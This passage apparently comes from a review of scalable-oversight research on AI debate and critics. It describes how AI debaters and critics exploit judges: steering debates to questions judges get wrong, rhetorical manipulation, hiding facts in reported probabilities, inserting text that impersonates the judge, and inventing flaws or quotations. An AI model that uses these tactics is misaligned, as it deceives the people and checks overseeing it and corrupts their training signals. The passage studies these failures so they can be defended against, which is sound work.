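There is little sign that the judges checked. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers that Jiang and colleagues examined. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultant who was right persuaded the other. When the wrong one prevailed, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never rejected the answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably,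 and concede that the method is vulnerable to dishonest ones. Debate gives one system a reason to expose the other's lies, but here the judge would almost always have accepted a false answer that both consultants agreed on.

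## Steering a debate towards questions people get wrong

All the guarantees for debate assume that the judge answers the leaf question correctly. People make mistakes, so a developer can at best hope for a low average error rate. But that average describes questions drawn at random, and in a debate the competitors choose which question the judge answers.

### One error in a million leaves

Suppose people answer 99.9% of leaf questions correctly, and a tree has 10,000 leaves. They would then get about ten of the tree's leaf questions wrong. A debate that ended on a random leaf would reach one of these ten about one time in a thousand. But a debater who knows where they are needs to reach only one, and 14 choices between two branches are enough to reach any leaf in a tree of this size.

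A single error by the judge can be enough to decide a debate wrongly. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate thinks 91 is prime, because it looks prime but is 7 × 13, and is right about every other number. Alice again claims that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, which is one too many because she counts 91. Bob correctly picks the half with the false figure in every round and arrives at 91. The judge rules that 91 is prime, and Alice wins. A dishonest Bob can use the same error against a true count. He picks the half that contains 91 in every round, and the judge then decides that Alice was wrong to leave it out.

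In the first of these debates, Bob could avoid losing by multiplying 7 by 13 for the judge. The errors that matter most are those that judges keep making after someone has explained them, or that an honest opponent doesn't anticipate.

Voudouris treats this as a hard version of the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party relies on another whose incentives differ and whose work it can only partly observe. Here the agent is also more capable than the principal and can learn to exploit that advantage. In a debate, it can do so by steering the argument towards questions the judge is likely to get wrong. This is a form of judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues describe *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as an urgent call for solutions, with a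 theoretical argument that juries could help.

Letting debaters choose the question could instead make the judge more reliable. In an online comment, marie db argued that a judge in a recursive debate evaluates only one subclaim, which is probably easier than evaluating the whole answer. The debaters find the subclaim that each is most likely to win on. People might therefore give good answers to more questions through debate than through direct supervision.

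This is plausible for the average leaf. But the subclaim a debater is most likely to win on may be one where the evidence is clear or one where the judge is wrong. That depends on how many errors remain at the leaves and how well the debaters can predict them.

Some uses of debate can tolerate occasional mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that a company uses internally to automate alignment research. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think it reasonable to treat this setting as low-stakes, meaning that a small number of mistakes is acceptable. A low average error rate would then be enough, provided it holds for the questions that debates actually produce.

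### An allowance for human error

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate in 2018, formalized the problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025). He models people as an oracle, H, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. A procedure, M, combines many such answers into a conclusion, and is typically a tree with human answers at its leaves. Running all of M would take too long, so developers use a debate to skip most of the steps.

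For the debate to be safe, M has to cope with H's errors. M can handle random errors by asking the same question several times. If H is systematically wrong about a question, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving calls this "a lot to ask of M".

He therefore adds an assumption, which he calls G, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. The distribution gives the probability of each question coming up. If developers know where some of the errors are, they can hopefully deal with those separately.

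Irving then lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, select a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions, as measured by μ. Whenever the judge has to answer a question from this set during the debate, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

Letting Bob change some of the judge's answers, even correct ones, stops Alice from winning with a false claim that depends on the judge's mistakes. If G is true, Bob's allowance covers all of those mistakes, so he can substitute the correct answer to each of those questions. In the prime-counting debate, he would overrule the judge on 91 and Alice would lose. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, wherever they occur.

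The drawback is that Alice may lose even when she is right. Suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 leaf questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a hypothesis, and each paper is one leaf question. If 60 papers support it, she still has a majority of 50 after Bob reverses ten. But if only 59 do, he can reduce the number to 49 and she loses. If she relies instead on a proof in which every step is necessary, he can defeat it by overruling one step.

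Irving was less sure what happens when debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do. Bob could then use only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, and the judge's actual errors may not form such a set. Irving's intuition was that some meaningful guarantee would remain, but he was not confident.

### Ordinary questions and debate questions

G is meaningless until someone specifies the distribution μ. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution of questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. The two can be very different.

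Suppose researchers tested people on a billion ordinary questions and found that they got a million wrong, or 0.1%. Trained debaters might end every debate on one of those million questions. The judges would then be wrong every time, even though they err on only 0.1% of ordinary questions. In general, if people get a fraction ε of ordinary questions wrong, debaters can multiply the error rate by up to 1/ε, which is 1,000 here. Irving warns that debaters might concentrate on "some alien distribution of questions" that lies almost entirely within the small fraction people get wrong.

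Measuring errors against the induced distribution avoids this gap. Developers may not know the natural distribution, but they can always observe the induced one by running the trained debaters and recording which questions reach the judge. But the induced distribution changes as the debaters learn, so an earlier error rate is weak evidence about debaters who have since learned which questions the judges get wrong. G remains an assumption about how often people are right, whichever distribution developers choose.

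Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down, so Irving borrows the idea of a saved copy from cross-examination. Once the debate's main question is known, developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff. They ask Cliff whether a leaf question belongs to Bob's set, and reset him after every answer so that earlier questions can't influence him. They also draw questions at random from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. With ε at 0.1%, he should reject no more than about ten in 10,000. Alice and Bob know how Cliff will respond, and Bob may overrule the judge only where Cliff rejects the question.

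Cliff's task is demanding because, before the debate goes down any branch, he must work out which of the judge's answers will matter anywhere in the tree. Irving suggested building up Cliff's choices gradually during the debate, but did not know how to do this. Different branches can lead to the same question, so Bob can't simply divide his allowance among the branches.

### Wei Dai's objections

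In the comments, Wei Dai, who had earlier questioned amplification and the first debate proposal, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but Dai objected that for many of the questions that matter, no one has correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving gave two replies. First, more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers, as when a team of experts spends longer on a question. Comparing their answers with those of ordinary judges would give some information about ε if researchers also knew μ, which is hard to determine. Second, developers could set ε by what is useful, raising it until the system stops making progress on the intended work, such as AI safety research, and then reducing it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way.

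Neither reply fully solves the problem. A comparison with experts reveals only the errors that experts don't share. Tuning for usefulness finds the largest ε that still allows progress, which may be smaller than people's true error rate. If people err on 1% of the questions but progress stops once ε reaches 0.5%, the guarantee fails at every ε the developers can use.

Wei Dai also objected that the allowance might let Bob win almost everything. He replaced the human with an oracle that always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, a problem that no program can solve in general. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and μ gives every program the same weight. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to T, so Bob can put them all in his set and overrule the oracle on each. Alice then has to prove her answer without the oracle's help, even though the oracle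 is always right.

Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob can choose his set after seeing the main question. He can in the version with Cliff, because developers save Cliff at that point. In reply, Irving addressed only the choice of ε.

The objection applies to any question that depends on a narrow body of evidence. Whether a new AI model is hiding its goals may depend on a few hundred facts about that model. These are a tiny fraction of everything people might be asked, so Bob could overrule them all. If ε were measured only on questions that arise in debates about this model, Bob could overrule no more than a small share of the relevant facts. But developers would then need a separate estimate of human error for each topic, and these estimates are hardest to get for the topics where developers most need debate.

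### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

In Irving's model, the judge's errors are fixed before the debate starts, so a debater can only look for them. In a real debate, the judge reads the leaf question together with the arguments about it, so a debater can also cause errors. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a more complex theory of human error for this reason. Illness or haste may produce mostly random mistakes, but manipulation produces mistakes in a direction someone has chosen.

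*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can shift verdicts even when an opponent is present. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many earlier readers had thought that person guilty. The debaters described the case, made their accusations, and then replied to each other. They could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

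For each of the four stories, the researchers generated one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative style, for a total of 68 dialogues. The manipulative side argued for the truth in half of the 16, which separates the effect of the style from that of being right. The 369 participants were recruited online and had not read the stories. Each read one dialogue and named the suspect they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

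On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used the manipulative style and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift is roughly half the difference between these two percentages.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards that debater |
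|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Rearranged the argument to exploit the weight people give to early information | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added no substance | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas and straw men | 7.1 points |

None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, because only a fraction of the participants saw each style. There was also no evidence that some styles had stronger effects than others. The result for verbosity came closest to significance, but it is the hardest to interpret, since people can legitimately prefer a side because it gives an extra reason.

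The opponent could not respond to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches to keep everything else constant. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the original speech, and could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can do this. The experiment shows that judges are susceptible to these styles when no one objects to them, but not how much of the effect would remain if the opponent objected.

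The researchers also selected the dialogues for effectiveness. Six language models judged each one, and the researchers generated a new version unless the manipulation moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulation that had already passed a test, as it would after training against a judge, and an untested attempt might achieve less. But the debaters knew nothing about the individual participants and had only followed instructions to use a certain style, so training could find better methods. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained against an AI judge learned to write lines such as "The judge is convinced".

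After giving their verdict, only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the style. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This fits the hope that an opponent can neutralise manipulation by exposing it, but people who had already rejected an argument may also have been readier to call it biased.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues read this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was fixed within each story. That side spoke first in two stories and second in two others, and the second pair may simply have been harder. Among the 242 participants who explained their decision, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. This is a stronger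 clue to what helps judges, but no one has yet tested whether telling them to concentrate on physical evidence would help.

An opposing debater can help judges who already hold a false belief, but helps them less than other judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while advice from a single AI consultant lowered it by 1.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2% among people with mainstream views on the pandemic, but only 4.7% among sceptics. A debater who looks for questions the judge starts out wrong about will therefore find the ones where an opponent helps least.

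### Judges who expect the system to be right

The judge's opinion of the AI system is another predictable source of error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges who knew that a system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

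Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and estimated the probabilities again. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research in order to check its answer.

The suggestions made no significant difference. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Someone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 without any research would have scored 75%.

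After researching the questions, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Many had looked for a contradiction and, when they found none, took that as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The result held for a later group, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

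Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But even an unbiased judge could reasonably become somewhat more confident. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should then become 81% confident in the answer, up from 75%. This would also happen with the 70% of wrong answers that the research fails to expose. Participants did gain less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research had some value. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the increase was due to bias, but a debater defending a false claim benefits either way, as long as the claim is hard to disprove in 20 minutes.

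Better suggestions might have helped. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. This is a problem whenever the supervised system suggests where its judge should look. GPT-4 had no reason to mislead anyone, but a system trying to hide an error could offer equally unhelpful suggestions without arousing suspicion.

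*Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the same work, includes a group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were also right 73% of the time, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58.3%. The wider spread may be chance, since the group was so small, but it is consistent with the idea that seeing the system's answer moves both good and bad judges' accuracy towards the system's.

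The longer version also reports an experiment that is more favourable to debate. The researchers asked 192 people four questions each and let them discuss these freely with an AI model. Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. They answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the model alone. The overall benefit of reading both sides was not statistically significant, but participants who had done so were significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The result suggests that opposing arguments are most useful when the judge would otherwise accept the model's mistake, even if they add little to the average score.

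Deference may also explain an encouraging earlier result. Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who reached a wrong one sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. People talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't show that conversation did harm. But it fits a simple strategy in which participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy only helps while people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong, so it offers no protection with a model that outperforms them on everything.

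In these experiments, participants saw the system's answer before they began to check it. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may be biased even without being shown the answer, because they can often guess it. Someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful about being aligned knows what the model would say. The reviewer of the safety report is in this position before the debate starts, because the report concludes that the new model is safe, the AI system that wrote it is usually right, and the company would like to release the model. The system defending the report can win by keeping the debate on points where the reviewer will find nothing to contradict the report.

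### True statements that mislead

A debater can also mislead a judge with true statements, as in the earlier example of a sound safety report that casts suspicion on a competitor's model. Holland and colleagues describe a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance is the cause.

Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as having a task objective, Φ, which is to win, and a latent objective, Ψ, which is whatever else it wants. It maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective, while keeping its expected success at the task above some threshold.

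Their theorems, from September 2026, concern how much a debate can reveal about a hidden fact that the judge did not ask about, which is a more limited question than framing. Their example is a search for any marked item in a long list. Suppose one half of the list holds three quarters of the marked items. Someone who names a marked item at random will name one from that half 75% of the time, so even an unbiased correct answer is evidence about where the others are. A debater who chooses the item deliberately can strengthen or distort this evidence while still answering correctly.

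In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can encode a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting all the probabilities she reports slightly up or down. The theorem guarantees that this barely changes her chance of winning if each shift, Δ, is less than 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and increases with the computation's sensitivity to errors. The guarantee therefore covers shifts only up to about 0.04 percentage points. The amount she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until she has conveyed a constant share of the hidden fact.

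At the largest shift, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. This figure is rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but the method clearly suits very long computations better than a debate that a person could read. Ordinary language gives a debater much more freedom than an adjustment of 0.04 points, because the debater can choose its examples, their order and their emphasis. No theorem yet establishes how much it can convey this way.

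Holland and colleagues address this by letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's deviations over a window of W rounds, which catches a constant shift of 1/(d√W) or more. A window of 256 rounds detects the largest shift that she could safely make before. She then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60%. The judge has to do more work, because checking the average means checking every round in the window. The test also detects only deviations in a constant direction. If Alice alternated between upward and downward shifts in a pattern that the intended reader knew, the shifts would cancel out and pass.

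Holland and colleagues also note that a debate can influence the judge's later decisions. Suppose the reviewer of the safety report reaches the correct verdict in one debate but comes away with the false impression that the new model can't recognise tests. If the next debate is about whether the twelve tests count as independent evidence, the reviewer starts it with a belief that favours the wrong answer. Debaters who plan over several debates could therefore increase the number of questions a judge gets wrong, and an estimate of ε made before the first debate would be too low by the second. Using a new judge for every debate would prevent this, but each judge would have to learn the subject from the debaters.

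## Critics, and who checks them

A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's output for a judge. If the reviewer of the safety report overlooks the failed test near the end of the summary, a critic can point to it. But developers often base the critic's reward on the judge's verdict, as they do for the system it criticises. The critic then gets the same reward for an invented flaw as for a real one, provided the judge believes it.

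### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on how training models for approval affects human judges who have no critic. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human judgment to provide the rewards. They then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to check each program.

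Training barely improved correctness, but the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Many of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The original study is weak evidence that ordinary training leads people to accept more wrong answers, though training on a badly flawed reward may well have this effect.

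### A solver trained against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can protect an AI judge during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings as the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task any better.

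The solver, a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. When the judge tried the problems itself, it answered correctly 66.7% of the time. The solver started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it. Kenton and colleagues chose this setup because they expect developers to use existing models to judge stronger successors during training.

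In the solver-only baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, a critic read the solution and wrote an attack on it before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles, and neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's reasoning.

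Another training run replaced the judge with a program that checked each answer against the correct one. Its results give a rough upper limit on what better judging could achieve. The other runs used the correct answers only to measure the results.

On problems not used in training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between using the judge's verdicts as the reward and using true answers.

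The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because developers who train on tasks without known answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop there. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained reliable for much longer.

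The solver-only model learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained against a critic did not learn to insert such commentary, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

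Tricks that worked on the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while the skills needed to solve problems are more specific to each problem. If so, a small number of exploitable problems in the training data could teach a model to mislead its judge on almost any problem.

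The two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest, and the two conditions differed in more than the critic. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the solver hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. Presenting the solution as short numbered steps also led to a lower peak and a faster decline. Using numbered steps resembles splitting a question into parts, except that the same judge still read every part.

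### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate training worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. It wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

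Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, all kept training stable, but none made the critic honest. It often correctly identified steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over matters such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Its critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution for a "catastrophic" flaw. Early in training it frequently conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The critic learned the same behaviour whether or not it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because only rejections earned it a reward.

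In a plain-language account of the work, the researchers compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. They discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver becomes more accurate. This reasoning also assumes that the solver and the critic aren't cooperating. It doesn't apply to the safety report, where a person reads the critique to reach a decision.

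The length limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic can state in 150 words that all twelve tests assume the new model can't recognise testing, but it may need far more space to show that the assumption is false. A reviewer who doubts the criticism would need that evidence.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. The solver became more accurate, while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Both were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In debates where each side spoke twice, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The critic would begin by agreeing with the solution and then denounce it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

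A solver can improve under such a poor judge because training compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct answers, but it still rewards them five times as often as wrong ones, so training favors them. Once the critic persuades the judge to reject everything equally, training no longer favors correct answers.

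Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the problems, which came from an easier dataset. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. In the DeepMind experiment, the model had room to improve at both solving and criticising.

The length of the critiques may explain as much of the difference. In both experiments, the critic always gained from a rejection and had the last word in the main version of the debate, so neither feature can explain why the results differed. But Wells and colleagues allowed critiques of several hundred words, and the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge when it could write at length. Nobody has run the two set-ups with the same length limit, so this remains a guess.

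### A reply to the critic

The DeepMind researchers also tested a weaker judge, switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words so that it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge faster than it hacked the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in solver accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, solver accuracy was almost the same as with the standard judge and a critic but no reply. In preliminary runs, the extra round did not help the standard judge.

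The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied in bold type and capitals and made accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had when the solver could not reply, perhaps because the solver could now contest a fabricated quotation.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, and in one answer it revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It soon learned during training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. In some runs with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. That critic kept inventing arithmetic errors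 throughout training, and the judge kept believing them, although the solver still improved. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, because they only prompted the models to mislead and did not train them to.

### When a judge can use a critic

Truthful critics may have trouble persuading a judge too. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the true answers while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to abandon its first impression.

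Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as solver and critic and a weaker one as judge. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the models received no training during the experiment. The critic was free to agree with the solver if it considered the answer correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its own answer without a critic.

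The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. It also shows how often the judge did some checking of its own in a reviewed set of cases where its verdict was correct.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
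| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the top three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise what it had written.

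Whether criticism helps depends on how the critic compares with the judge. Developers often hope that a model will be a useful critic because it is better at checking answers than at producing them, but this was true of the stronger model in all five pairs, including the two in which criticism achieved nothing.

Where the critic helped, it mainly led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers. The rate of these mistakes fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In training, reducing these mistakes is more valuable than reducing rejections of right answers, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the solver for it. On programming problems, adding a second independent solver to argue for an answer did not produce the same benefit.

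The experiment covered only five pairs, and both conditions failed together in two of them, so it can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The gain for the largest Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without replies to the critic in 94% to 99% of cases. This finding can be reconciled with the DeepMind result, because the critics here had not been trained to win. They rarely fabricated objections, so the solver had little to correct. Replies may become useful only after training has taught the critic to fabricate objections.

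### Critiques of critiques

If a critic may bluff, one remedy is to have someone check the critic. The case for this extends the familiar assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A critique is also work, so evaluating a critique should be easier than writing one, and evaluating that evaluation should be easier still. A reviewer might need weeks to find the contradiction on page 212 of the safety report, but only minutes to check a critic's claim that it is there.

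In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), Xueru Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators. Some people answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, people read two answers and two critiques before answering. Each task had 64 questions.

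The people who read critiques benefited from other people's work, so their higher accuracy might only reflect the extra effort. The researchers therefore compared them with majority votes that used about the same total effort. The last column shows the better of two such votes, one among people who had answered alone and one among people who had written critiques.

| Task | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote at equal effort |
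|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, people were at least as confident as before, and they usually needed no more time. But most of the improvement disappears when the results are compared with voting. The largest remaining advantage is four points in mathematics, or fewer than three questions out of 64, and there is none in Chinese reading. A further level, tested on two of the tasks, beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. The results are compatible with the hypothesis that each level is easier to judge, but they are far from establishing it.

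The same people then evaluated AI models on harder mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than they did. Two Qwen models of different sizes wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques. On their own, people were right 43.8% of the time in mathematics and 34.4% in English. After reading two answers from the larger model, they reached 68.8% and 67.2%, slightly better than the model's own 63.3% and 65.6%, so they did not simply copy it.

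Further levels were less reliable. Human accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four combinations of model and subject, by the equivalent of one to three questions out of 64. In the fourth, it had already fallen one level earlier. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they offer little support for the idea that lengthening the chain keeps making the judge's task easier.

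When AI models performed every role, higher levels often added nothing. On difficult science questions, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was right 24.4% of the time as a critic and 22.6% as a critic of critics. Wen, Lou and colleagues also grouped the results by whether the two texts a model had to evaluate were right or wrong. When both were wrong, Gemma found the right answer 13.6% of the time as a critic, 4.8% at the next level and 2.7% at the one after that. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters never exceeded 1.6%. When both texts contain an error, the levels above almost always pass it on, much as panels of AI judges agree on shared mistakes.

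Nobody in these experiments gained anything by misleading the next reader. The results are therefore about honest mistakes, and we can infer little from them about a critic trained to win.

### A verifier for the verifier

A critic can learn to invent flaws even when it is rewarded for matching expert scores rather than for persuading a judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a verifier to evaluate mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found and predicted the score, and its reward depended on how close the prediction was. If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could name an imaginary error, predict 0.5 and receive the full reward.

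Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier listed existed and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by an imaginary error could receive no reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier's ratings were used both to set the reward and to measure quality, so part of the increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly but that were no better.

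Other results suggest that the checking was real. The researchers used the two models to label new proofs automatically, and in the last two rounds of training this replaced human labelling entirely. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgment. Human experts judged that the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The meta-verifier protects against falsely reported errors much better than against missed ones. In the automatic labelling, several verifiers examined each proof, and the meta-verifier reviewed only the analyses that reported a problem. If no verifier found a genuine problem, the proof was labelled correct. More verifiers are more likely to catch an error, but if they all miss it, the flawed proof enters the training data as an example of a good one. Similarly, it is easy to check a claim that page 212 of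 a 300-page report contains a contradiction, but confirming that the other 299 pages contain none is as hard as reviewing the report again.

### Flaws a critic can and cannot cover

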